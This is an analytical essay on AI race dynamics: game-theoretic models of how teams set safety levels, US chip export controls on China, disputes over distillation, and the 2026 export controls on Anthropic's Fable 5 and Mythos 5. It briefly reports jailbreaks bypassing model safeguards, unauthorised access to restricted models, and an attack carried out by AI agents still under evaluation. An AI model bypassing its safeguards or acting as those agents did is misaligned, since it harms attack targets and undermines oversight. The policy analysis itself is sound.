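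The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to only a tenth of the range of ability. If µ is 0.5, a team with no ability can beat a fully careful team of the highest ability by dropping every precaution.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − η, where η is enmity. At η = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

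Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. They find it under three conditions:

- **No information.** No team knows any capability, including its own. All choose s = µ / (ηn), or 1 if that is smaller.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = x / (ηn − η + 1), again up to 1. Able teams are careful and weak ones are reckless.
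- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. The best team chooses s = Δ / η, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second.

The last formula comes from the second team's temptation to overtake. Suppose η = 1 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.2, the second team could win by taking almost no precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

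For two teams with η = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas show disaster risk rising from 0% with no information to 33% with private information and 42% with public information. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. With public information, two very able teams will also be reckless if they see that they are evenly matched.

Public information isn't always the most dangerous condition, however. At η = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk for two teams is 50% if neither knows any capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own, but falls to 67% if each can also see the other's. The abstract of the 2016 journal version of *Racing to the precipice* summarizes the finding more simply, saying that danger rises with knowledge, but makes this conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

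In the no-information condition, teams don't know how good they are at building AI, but they know exactly how much risk they are taking. The condition therefore doesn't justify developers avoiding safety tests for fear of the results.

### Adding luck to the race

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one. In real research, a weaker group sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the earlier model but let luck play a part. Two states compete, and each one's performance is its capability minus its safety level:

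k = x − s

The chance that state i beats state j is

e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where e is the base of natural logarithms and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain, as in the earlier model. State i's expected payoff is

s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × P(j wins)

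The first part is the value of winning with a working system, and the second is the smaller value of a rival's success. A disaster adds nothing to either part.

A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 60% of the time at m = 2 and about 98% of the time at m = 20. If two states are evenly matched at m = 2, giving up 0.2 of safety raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%, which isn't worth the added risk of disaster. At m = 20, it raises the chance from 50% to about 98%, so both states reduce safety until neither gains by reducing it further. Evenly matched states that can see each other both settle at a safety level of s = 2 / (mη), or at 1 if that is smaller. With η = 0.9, they take full precautions at m = 2, but their safety level falls to 0.11 at m = 20.

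Solving the payoff function for unequal states, again with η = 0.9, gives the risk of disaster when both can see the gap between them:

| Gap in capability | Risk at m = 2 | Risk at m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 54% |
| 1 | 5% | 4% |

The bottom right figure is low because a state that is ahead by 1 can take full precautions and still win about 95% of the time. The state behind it takes hardly any precautions, but it rarely wins.

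Now suppose each state knows only its own capability. In the less decisive race, a weak state assumes it is probably behind and cuts corners, and with luck it sometimes wins with an unsafe system. If two weak states could see that they were level, both would take full care, so public information is safer in this race. In the more decisive race, a strong state that can't see its rival expects to win, so it takes some caution. Two strong states abandon that caution if they discover they are level, which makes public information more dangerous.

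Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risks for η = 0.9 and µ = 1.44 and find that the switch happens at m = 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Beyond that point, public information increases the risk modestly at these values. At m = 20, the average risk with public information is roughly 55%, while the risk with private information stays below 49%. As m grows without limit, both approach 49%. But the increase depends on how much the states' abilities vary. If µ is 4, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of 21% with public information and 8% with private.

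Enmity raises the risk under all three conditions. Enmity can be high because the states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Two bitter enemies developing slightly better fighter jets would have little reason to abandon safety, since neither would lose much by coming second.

### Missiles, satellites and a hidden bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information.

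Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of a large gap that was private. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. Later events fit their argument less well, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

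Sputnik is the example of a small gap that became public. The United States launched its own satellite only four months later, after reviving a delayed project. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear programme hidden. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking a race. In the fourth case, the gap is large and well known, and most states without nuclear weapons have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than start a race they would probably lose.

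These cases show that both effects can happen, but not which is more common. It is also hard to tell from history whether secrecy makes a race dangerous, because competition may cause both the secrecy and the danger. American physicists, for example, began to withhold their fission results only when a bomb looked achievable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also lists secrecy among the likely effects of racing.

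The bomb is also the best example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference an extra year of effort would make. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and it greatly increased its spending.

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as most frontier models are. But a developer can be months ahead without gaining a permanent advantage, which suggests decisiveness is lower. States act on what they believe, so exaggerated claims that the next model will settle the contest could make them cut corners.

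### Hiding techniques and hiding progress

Both models concern what competitors know about each other's progress. Knowledge of a rival's techniques has a different effect, because a laggard that learns how the leader trained its model can catch up. In the example with m = 20, if the laggard closed a gap of 1 and both states knew it, the risk of disaster would rise from 4% to 89%.

A restriction that hides techniques but reveals capability levels could therefore make a race less dangerous. For example, a rule could require developers to guard their training methods and model weights but publish capability test results. A leader that is well ahead would then keep its lead and see that it has time for safety work. If the restriction also hid capability levels, the leader might keep the same lead but couldn't be sure of it, so it would have less reason to slow down. The laggard may also overestimate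 the leader, as the US Air Force did.

This advantage disappears when the competitors are close. In a decisive race between near-equals, both sides would learn from published test results that they could win by being slightly less cautious. Frontier AI may well be such a race, since Salvador estimates that no lead lasts longer than a year. Announcing a capability can also give away part of the technique, because rivals learn that the goal is achievable.

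Competition already leads AI developers to hide their methods, so a rule that made them guard those methods more closely would change little. A rule that led them to conceal strong unreleased models would change more, because rivals would then have to guess at each other's capabilities as well as their methods.

If developers report their capabilities to a regulator in confidence and the reports don't leak, competitors know no more about each other than before, but the regulator can now act. The chance of winning depends only on the difference in performance, so if the regulator makes two competitors raise their safety levels by the same amount, neither becomes less likely to win. At m = 20, if two equal competitors both went from a safety level of 0.11 to full safety, each would still win half the time, and each one's expected payoff would be nine times higher. Neither would do this alone,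 because it would almost certainly lose.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, so that officials can act before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system. It also warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so even an honest report could mislead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also see a role for compulsory transparency "even if just for government officials". But in their simulation games, the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events, and a regulator that collects such secrets gives thieves another target. A firm may also fear its own government because, as Bostrom points out, openness about capabilities makes it easier for a state to see when to take over a leading project.

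No regulator has authority over two rival states. For competing organisations, Bostrom suggests a trusted neutral party that could monitor each one's progress and help them coordinate. Such a party could confirm that both were keeping to an agreed safety level without telling either how far the other had progressed. Neither formal model includes such a party.

### What the models leave out

First, the models omit deception. Competitors either know a capability or don't, and nobody lies about it. Khrushchev's boast gave the United States false information, and honest disclosure might not have helped if the Americans had refused to believe it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real states also choose what to reveal and spy on each other. A published capability level counts as public information only if rivals have some reason to trust it.

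The model with luck has only two competitors. Armstrong and colleagues allow more, and find that extra teams always increase the risk when information is public. When information is private, extra teams can raise or lower it. At η = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At µ = 6, the same change lowers it from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. In most of these settings, having fewer competitors would make the race safer. This counts against critics' objection that licensing would leave fewer companies in the industry, though that could have other drawbacks.

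In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI poorly, because the Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was still evaluating. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which the loser's precautions affect the outcome. Both states then take less care, because each bears the full performance loss from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In a preprint of the article, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two of their simplifying assumptions about safety and performance as restrictive: that each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount, and that states know what their safety research will achieve.

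The models also assume that every competitor enters the race and that the winner deploys the technology immediately. *Safety Not Guaranteed* instead examines when states will deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state holds off deploying unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, a larger gap makes the race riskier when the rivals are bitter enemies. A leader that reveals a large lead may therefore calm a moderately hostile rival but alarm a bitter enemy.

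Finally, each competitor in both models chooses its safety level only once, whereas real developers choose repeatedly and can respond to what others did. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes repeated choices in a race game with many rounds and two or more companies. In each round, a company moves either one step safely, at a cost, or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe steps add to the chance of a setback, which can affect only the eventual winner.

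*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's unsafe choices in a similar race depended on their position and on what had happened earlier in the game. Once the analysis controlled for both, the players' general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict their choices. The analysis was exploratory, and the players risked their own prize rather than a disaster for everyone. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that players who see they are behind will become more careful.

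Secrecy also does more harm when competitors interact repeatedly. Two competitors can agree to go slowly if each expects the other to speed up in response to cheating, but only if they can detect the cheating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Delay can hide capabilities too. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can observe a firm's internal progress only after a lag before deployment. A restriction that leads firms to keep strong models in-house for longer could therefore weaken an agreement to slow down, even if the same secrecy would make the race safer when firms choose only once.

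## Whether denying technology to a rival state deepens distrust

Distrust concerns another party's intentions, not its capabilities. The United States knows that British submarines carry nuclear missiles able to destroy American cities, yet it doesn't fear an attack. It could know exactly how many AI chips China has and still worry about how Beijing would use them. Openness about capabilities may therefore do little to reduce distrust, and a restriction can deepen distrust even if it doesn't increase secrecy. The best evidence comes from the limits the United States has placed on China's access to AI chips since October 2022.

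### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A state that feels unsafe buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are defensive, so it buys some too. Both end up poorer and less safe, although neither wanted a war.

Jervis named two conditions that make this worse, and he called a world in which both hold doubly dangerous. The first is that defensive and offensive measures look alike. A fortress can only defend territory, but a tank can also invade it, so a neighbour learns little about a state's intentions from its tanks. The second is that attack has the advantage over defence, because a state that expects whoever strikes first to win will think it too dangerous to wait. The belief has this effect even when it is wrong. In 1914 many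 European generals thought that attack had the advantage, although machine guns and trenches favoured the defender.

AI largely meets the condition that peaceful and hostile uses look alike. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or to break into computer networks, and nobody can tell which from outside the data centre. It is less clear whether AI favours attack, but officials often talk as if a small lead would settle the contest. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, put China six to nine months behind and concluded that every month counts. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit best known for careers advice, and it wants tighter enforcement of the chip rules.

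Export controls differ from the weapons Jervis discusses because they are meant to leave the other side with less computing power, whereas a state that arms itself may threaten its neighbour without meaning to. Some of the distrust that export controls cause correctly recognises this intent, so explaining the controls will not remove it.

### Telling precaution from containment

Rivals can't easily tell why a country adopts a measure that both makes the world safer and preserves that country's lead, because a cautious government and a hostile one would both want it. Suppose a Chinese official thinks the US government is equally likely to be cautious, wanting to prevent disasters, or hostile, wanting to hold China back. Suppose also that a cautious government would ban chip exports with a probability of 80% and a hostile one with a probability of 90%. After a ban, the official should raise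 the probability of hostility only from 50% to 53%, which is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8).

Now suppose the official also sees Washington placing few limits on its own developers. A cautious government would probably restrain them too, so the chance that it would choose denial alone might be 30%, while the chance for a hostile government would still be 90%. The official's estimate of hostility rises to 75%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning suggests that denial should cause more distrust when the state imposing it accepts no comparable restraint.

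The American chip controls are only a partial test of what would happen if a state denied technology purely for safety, because the US government had other aims. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing Chinese weapons, military planning and human-rights abuses, and did not mention accidents or AI escaping human control.

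Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since explicitly linked safety to advantage. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports his argument that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. If the lead is itself the safety measure, an official in Beijing who understands American policy perfectly can still conclude that Washington wants China to stay behind.

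### Four years of chip rules

The controls have tightened, loosened and tightened again.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to slower chips that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, had made for China to comply with the first rule |
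| December 2024 | Added the very fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Announced worldwide licensing of chips, which the Trump administration dropped in May |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, then relented in July |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

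The January 2025 plan also covered the weights of closed models but not those of open-weight models (Just Security, *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*).

Under the January 2026 rule, the US government no longer presumed that it would refuse a licence. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and chips that passed through the country on their way to China carried a 25% tariff. The tariff fits poorly with the security argument, since it does not make the chips less dangerous.

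By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The Associated Press reported these figures, which come from a congressional committee, in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

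In July an American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of those chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Around 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

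A day earlier, the Commerce Department had begun requiring American suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies a large amount of computing power, roughly that of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the department considers diversion to China more likely there.

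Beijing has described US export controls in much the same way since October 2022, when its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing them to preserve its technological hegemony. In June 2026 the commerce ministry objected to controls "under the pretext of national security", according to *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In November the foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion meant to suppress Chinese high-tech industries, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Because the wording barely changes between mild measures and severe ones, these statements are poor evidence of whether distrust has deepened, and how Beijing treats the chips it is allowed to buy is better evidence.

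### How far the controls slowed China

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. It attributes the production gap largely to export controls. Since 2019 the United States and the Netherlands have kept China from buying the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. China is also short of memory. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and otherwise relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

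Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these ratios suggest. On dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of the compute gap adds a little over three months to the expected lag.

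If China would have had between a quarter and a half of America's computing power without the controls, its expected lag from compute would be three to six and a half months instead of 13. By this rough estimate, the controls would have set China back six to ten months. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market, but demand seems strong, since Nvidia and AMD asked to sell them 3.4 million.

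Critics point out that Chinese models nearly caught up while the controls were in force. SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies technological competition with China, tracks both countries on an index of more than 50 benchmarks in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. It grew to about 9 by November 2025, and a later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 5 points ahead of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. American scores rose by about 1.2 points a month between January 2025 and Fable 5's release in June 2026, so a 5-point lead is roughly four months of progress.

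But R1 is weak evidence that the controls failed. DeepSeek trained the model underneath it, V3, on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 was also a fairly small training run. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is

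6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations set as a threshold in the 2023 US executive order. DeepSeek had found ways to get more out of less computing power, and a shortage of chips is a good reason to look for them. Chinese developers have kept scaling up since. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, about four times as many as V3, although total size alone doesn't determine training compute.

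People also get around the controls. According to 80,000 Hours, one smuggling network relabeled Nvidia chips with a made-up brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Chinese companies bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Renting was the largest channel. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. But enforcement makes a difference. When Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, under threat of American restrictions, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

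### Self-reliance

The opposing case is that the controls persuaded China never to depend on American chips again. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Beijing's response to the H200 partly supports him. When China had the chance to buy the H200, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, even though they were short of chips and the H200 was better than China's own.

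A government that gives up computing power now to be independent later is acting on distrust. That distrust was reasonable. Washington had blocked and then unblocked H20 sales within about three months in 2025, and any company that planned around the H200 would have lost its supply in November 2026. Chinese regulators also questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible tracking and shut-off functions in its chips.

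However, China wanted its own chip industry well before the October 2022 controls. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, set targets for domestic chips. The state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. This is consistent with the controls accelerating an existing policy, but three rounds are too few to tell how much of the acceleration the controls caused. Washington had also restricted sales to Huawei by 2019, so even the second round may partly have been a response to US restrictions.

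The controls could have both slowed China and strengthened its drive for self-reliance, because the two effects work on different timescales. A lack of chips limits what a company can train this year, while a new factory may take years to make a difference. Bessent thinks China's chip makers are "probably many years behind". 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to still come from American chips at the end of 2027. Pursuing self-reliance has so far left China with less computing power, and it will reduce American leverage only if it succeeds.

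### The distillation dispute

Denial can also make the state imposing it more distrustful when that state discovers its rival getting around the rules, as happened with distillation. A company short of chips can send a stronger model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, an effect 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

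Anthropic, which does not offer its Claude models in China, accuses four Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. SCSP reports its counts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

Nobody has independently verified these numbers, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The estimates for Alibaba also differ widely. SCSP's works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days in the spring of 2026, while 80,000 Hours gives more than 151 million over three months, or about 1.7 million a day.

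Distillation is a standard technique, and SCSP objects to the alleged deception rather than to the technique. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate what Chinese engineers achieved themselves from what they copied.

In July 2026, senior American officials said they would investigate Chinese companies for distillation and might impose sanctions. China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called the accusations baseless and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In the same statement, it asked Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI.

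The chip controls probably made distillation more attractive, but they were not necessary for it. Copying answers takes less work than discovering how to produce them, however many chips a company has. The dispute has nevertheless given each side a new reason to think badly of the other. Americans regard distillation as theft, while Chinese officials think the United States is withholding chips and then threatening sanctions when Chinese models do well anyway.

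### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American chip controls did not make cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety impossible, but they did take up part of the two governments' first official talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, nineteen months after the first chip rule. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. But in November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

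Talks resumed in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue, set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and meet again in November, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent's plans for the next session included sharing methods for testing models.

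November was a good test of whether the talks could survive new restrictions. The rule on renting came out on the 16th, three days before Xi and President Trump were due to meet in Shenzhen. On the 17th, Beijing threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between the two countries, but the leaders still met. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control.

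The follow-up session was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. If it did not, the chip rule is one possible reason, and a worsening trade dispute is another. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes an American warning that new Chinese regulations could let Beijing seize the assets of companies that comply with American export controls.

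Both governments agreed to the dialogue after four years of controls, which counts against the claim that denial rules out cooperation. But the dialogue has produced little so far. When the leaders met in Shenzhen, they still had to settle how the incident channel would work. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A stronger agreement faces other obstacles besides Chinese anger about chips. Trump declared at the same summit that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

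The choice of negotiators also makes safety hard to separate from technology denial. Bessent leads the American side, and his Treasury Department was one of the two bodies that directed the November chip rule. His Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, also handles the trade negotiations. Each side can therefore offer concessions on safety in return for concessions on chips or tariffs. This could help the talks continue when they reach an impasse on one subject, but it could also allow a tariff dispute to interrupt work on AI incidents.

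### Taiwan, espionage and the direction of cause

On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States restricted exports of memory chips, China responded by banning US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Such retaliation does not necessarily show distrust, because a state may retaliate simply to improve its bargaining position. China also cites the controls as a grievance, but it would have reason to do so even if they had not changed its opinion of the United States.

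Much of the distrust between the United States and China predated the chip controls. In August 2022, two months before the first controls, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling several military meetings, including talks on preventing accidents at sea. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks had little to do with AI chips, so distrust would probably have obstructed cooperation on dangerous technology even without chip controls.

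The talks on safety at sea allow a more direct comparison, and disputes over Taiwan seem to disrupt them more than chip restrictions do. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan stopped the talks in 2022, but Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports that the two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, immediately after the new chip rule. Warmer relations between the two leaders by then may account for some of the difference.

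Distrust can also lead a state to deny technology to a rival. Huang lost his post at Nvidia in November 2026 after reports that he had an affair with a woman whom the American government was investigating for possibly helping Chinese intelligence and chip smugglers. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule on renting to this controversy. If he is right, suspicion of espionage led to a restriction that gave Beijing another grievance.

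The controls have therefore most likely added to a distrust that already had other causes. Their effect is clearest in the chip trade, where Beijing turned down H200s that Chinese companies wanted, and much harder to find in the safety talks.

### Whether the delay is worth the distrust

Denying technology to a rival backfires only if the added distrust does more harm than the delay does good, which may depend on circumstances. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, denial would widen the gap in capability, which often reduces the risk of disaster, but it could also raise enmity, which increases that risk.

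Suppose that two states start level with an enmity of 0.5, and that denial opens a gap of 0.5 between them and raises enmity to 0.9. The risk of disaster falls from 80% to 54% in a highly decisive race (m = 20), but rises from zero to 5% in a less decisive one (m = 2). If the weaker state in the highly decisive race later catches up while enmity stays at 0.9, the risk rises to 89%, compared with 80% had there been no denial.

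The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much the chip controls raised enmity. But the calculation shows why the length of the delay matters. A state that denies technology to a rival gains time, which it needs to use for safety work or an agreement before the rival catches up. China's chip industry may be many years behind, but its best models trail by only about six months.

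## The 2026 controls on frontier models and the responses to them

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two finished AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model. The order cut off the models' users, many of them in allied countries, in one evening, whereas chip controls take months or years to affect what a rival can build. Four months later, China proposed export controls on its own best models. China had begun tightening control over its AI industry before June, though critics of AI restrictions could still see the proposal as one state's precaution provoking another's.

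### From Project Glasswing to the June directive

The episode began with a restriction Anthropic placed on itself. In April the company presented Claude Mythos Preview, whose cybersecurity skills drew attention from Wall Street and government officials. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Members could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces this kind of limited access to the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

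On 2 June, the White House published an executive order under which developers can voluntarily let the government preview their most capable models before any other trusted partner. The threshold above which this applies is classified. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos, which RUSI interprets as an attempt to make amends with European organisations.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against dangerous requests, including certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to fewer customers, with some of those safeguards lifted. A jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, might therefore turn the public model into something closer to the restricted one.

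Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, says Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the reason to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

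The directive also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if nothing leaves the country. This rule is hard to apply to a model that customers reach through an API, since a request may come from a customer's employee, an automated agent or a program built into a sales website. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

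The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick explained the decision by saying that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Bove, 2026). A foreign customer could take "alignment" to mean much more than protection against hackers.

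Accounts of Mythos 5's availability differ. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on both models, and access to both returned on 1 July. A week later, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), described Mythos as still available only to some "trusted" American organisations. Both accounts can be true if the government had ended the licence requirement but Mythos 5 remained a limited release, as it had been from the start. A foreign company without access was in much the same position whether the barrier was a licence requirement or a limited release.

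In August the White House was discussing a voluntary review of models before their release. The June directive makes it harder to say how voluntary such a review would be, because a developer that saw a competitor lose its main product overnight has good reason to cooperate. RUSI remarks about the government preview that the state can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

### The case for the American measures

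Supporters of the controls can point to an attack in late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A more capable model could presumably help such a group do more. But the attackers did this without Mythos, so the case for the controls depends on how much danger Fable 5 added to that already posed by models on sale.

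Matthew Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions two discoveries that reportedly changed the administration's mind: unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and users could bypass the guardrails of public models in limited cases. If so, both of Anthropic's ways of containing the capability, choosing users carefully and refusing dangerous requests, had partly failed. An official who learned of both within a short time could reasonably have wanted to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

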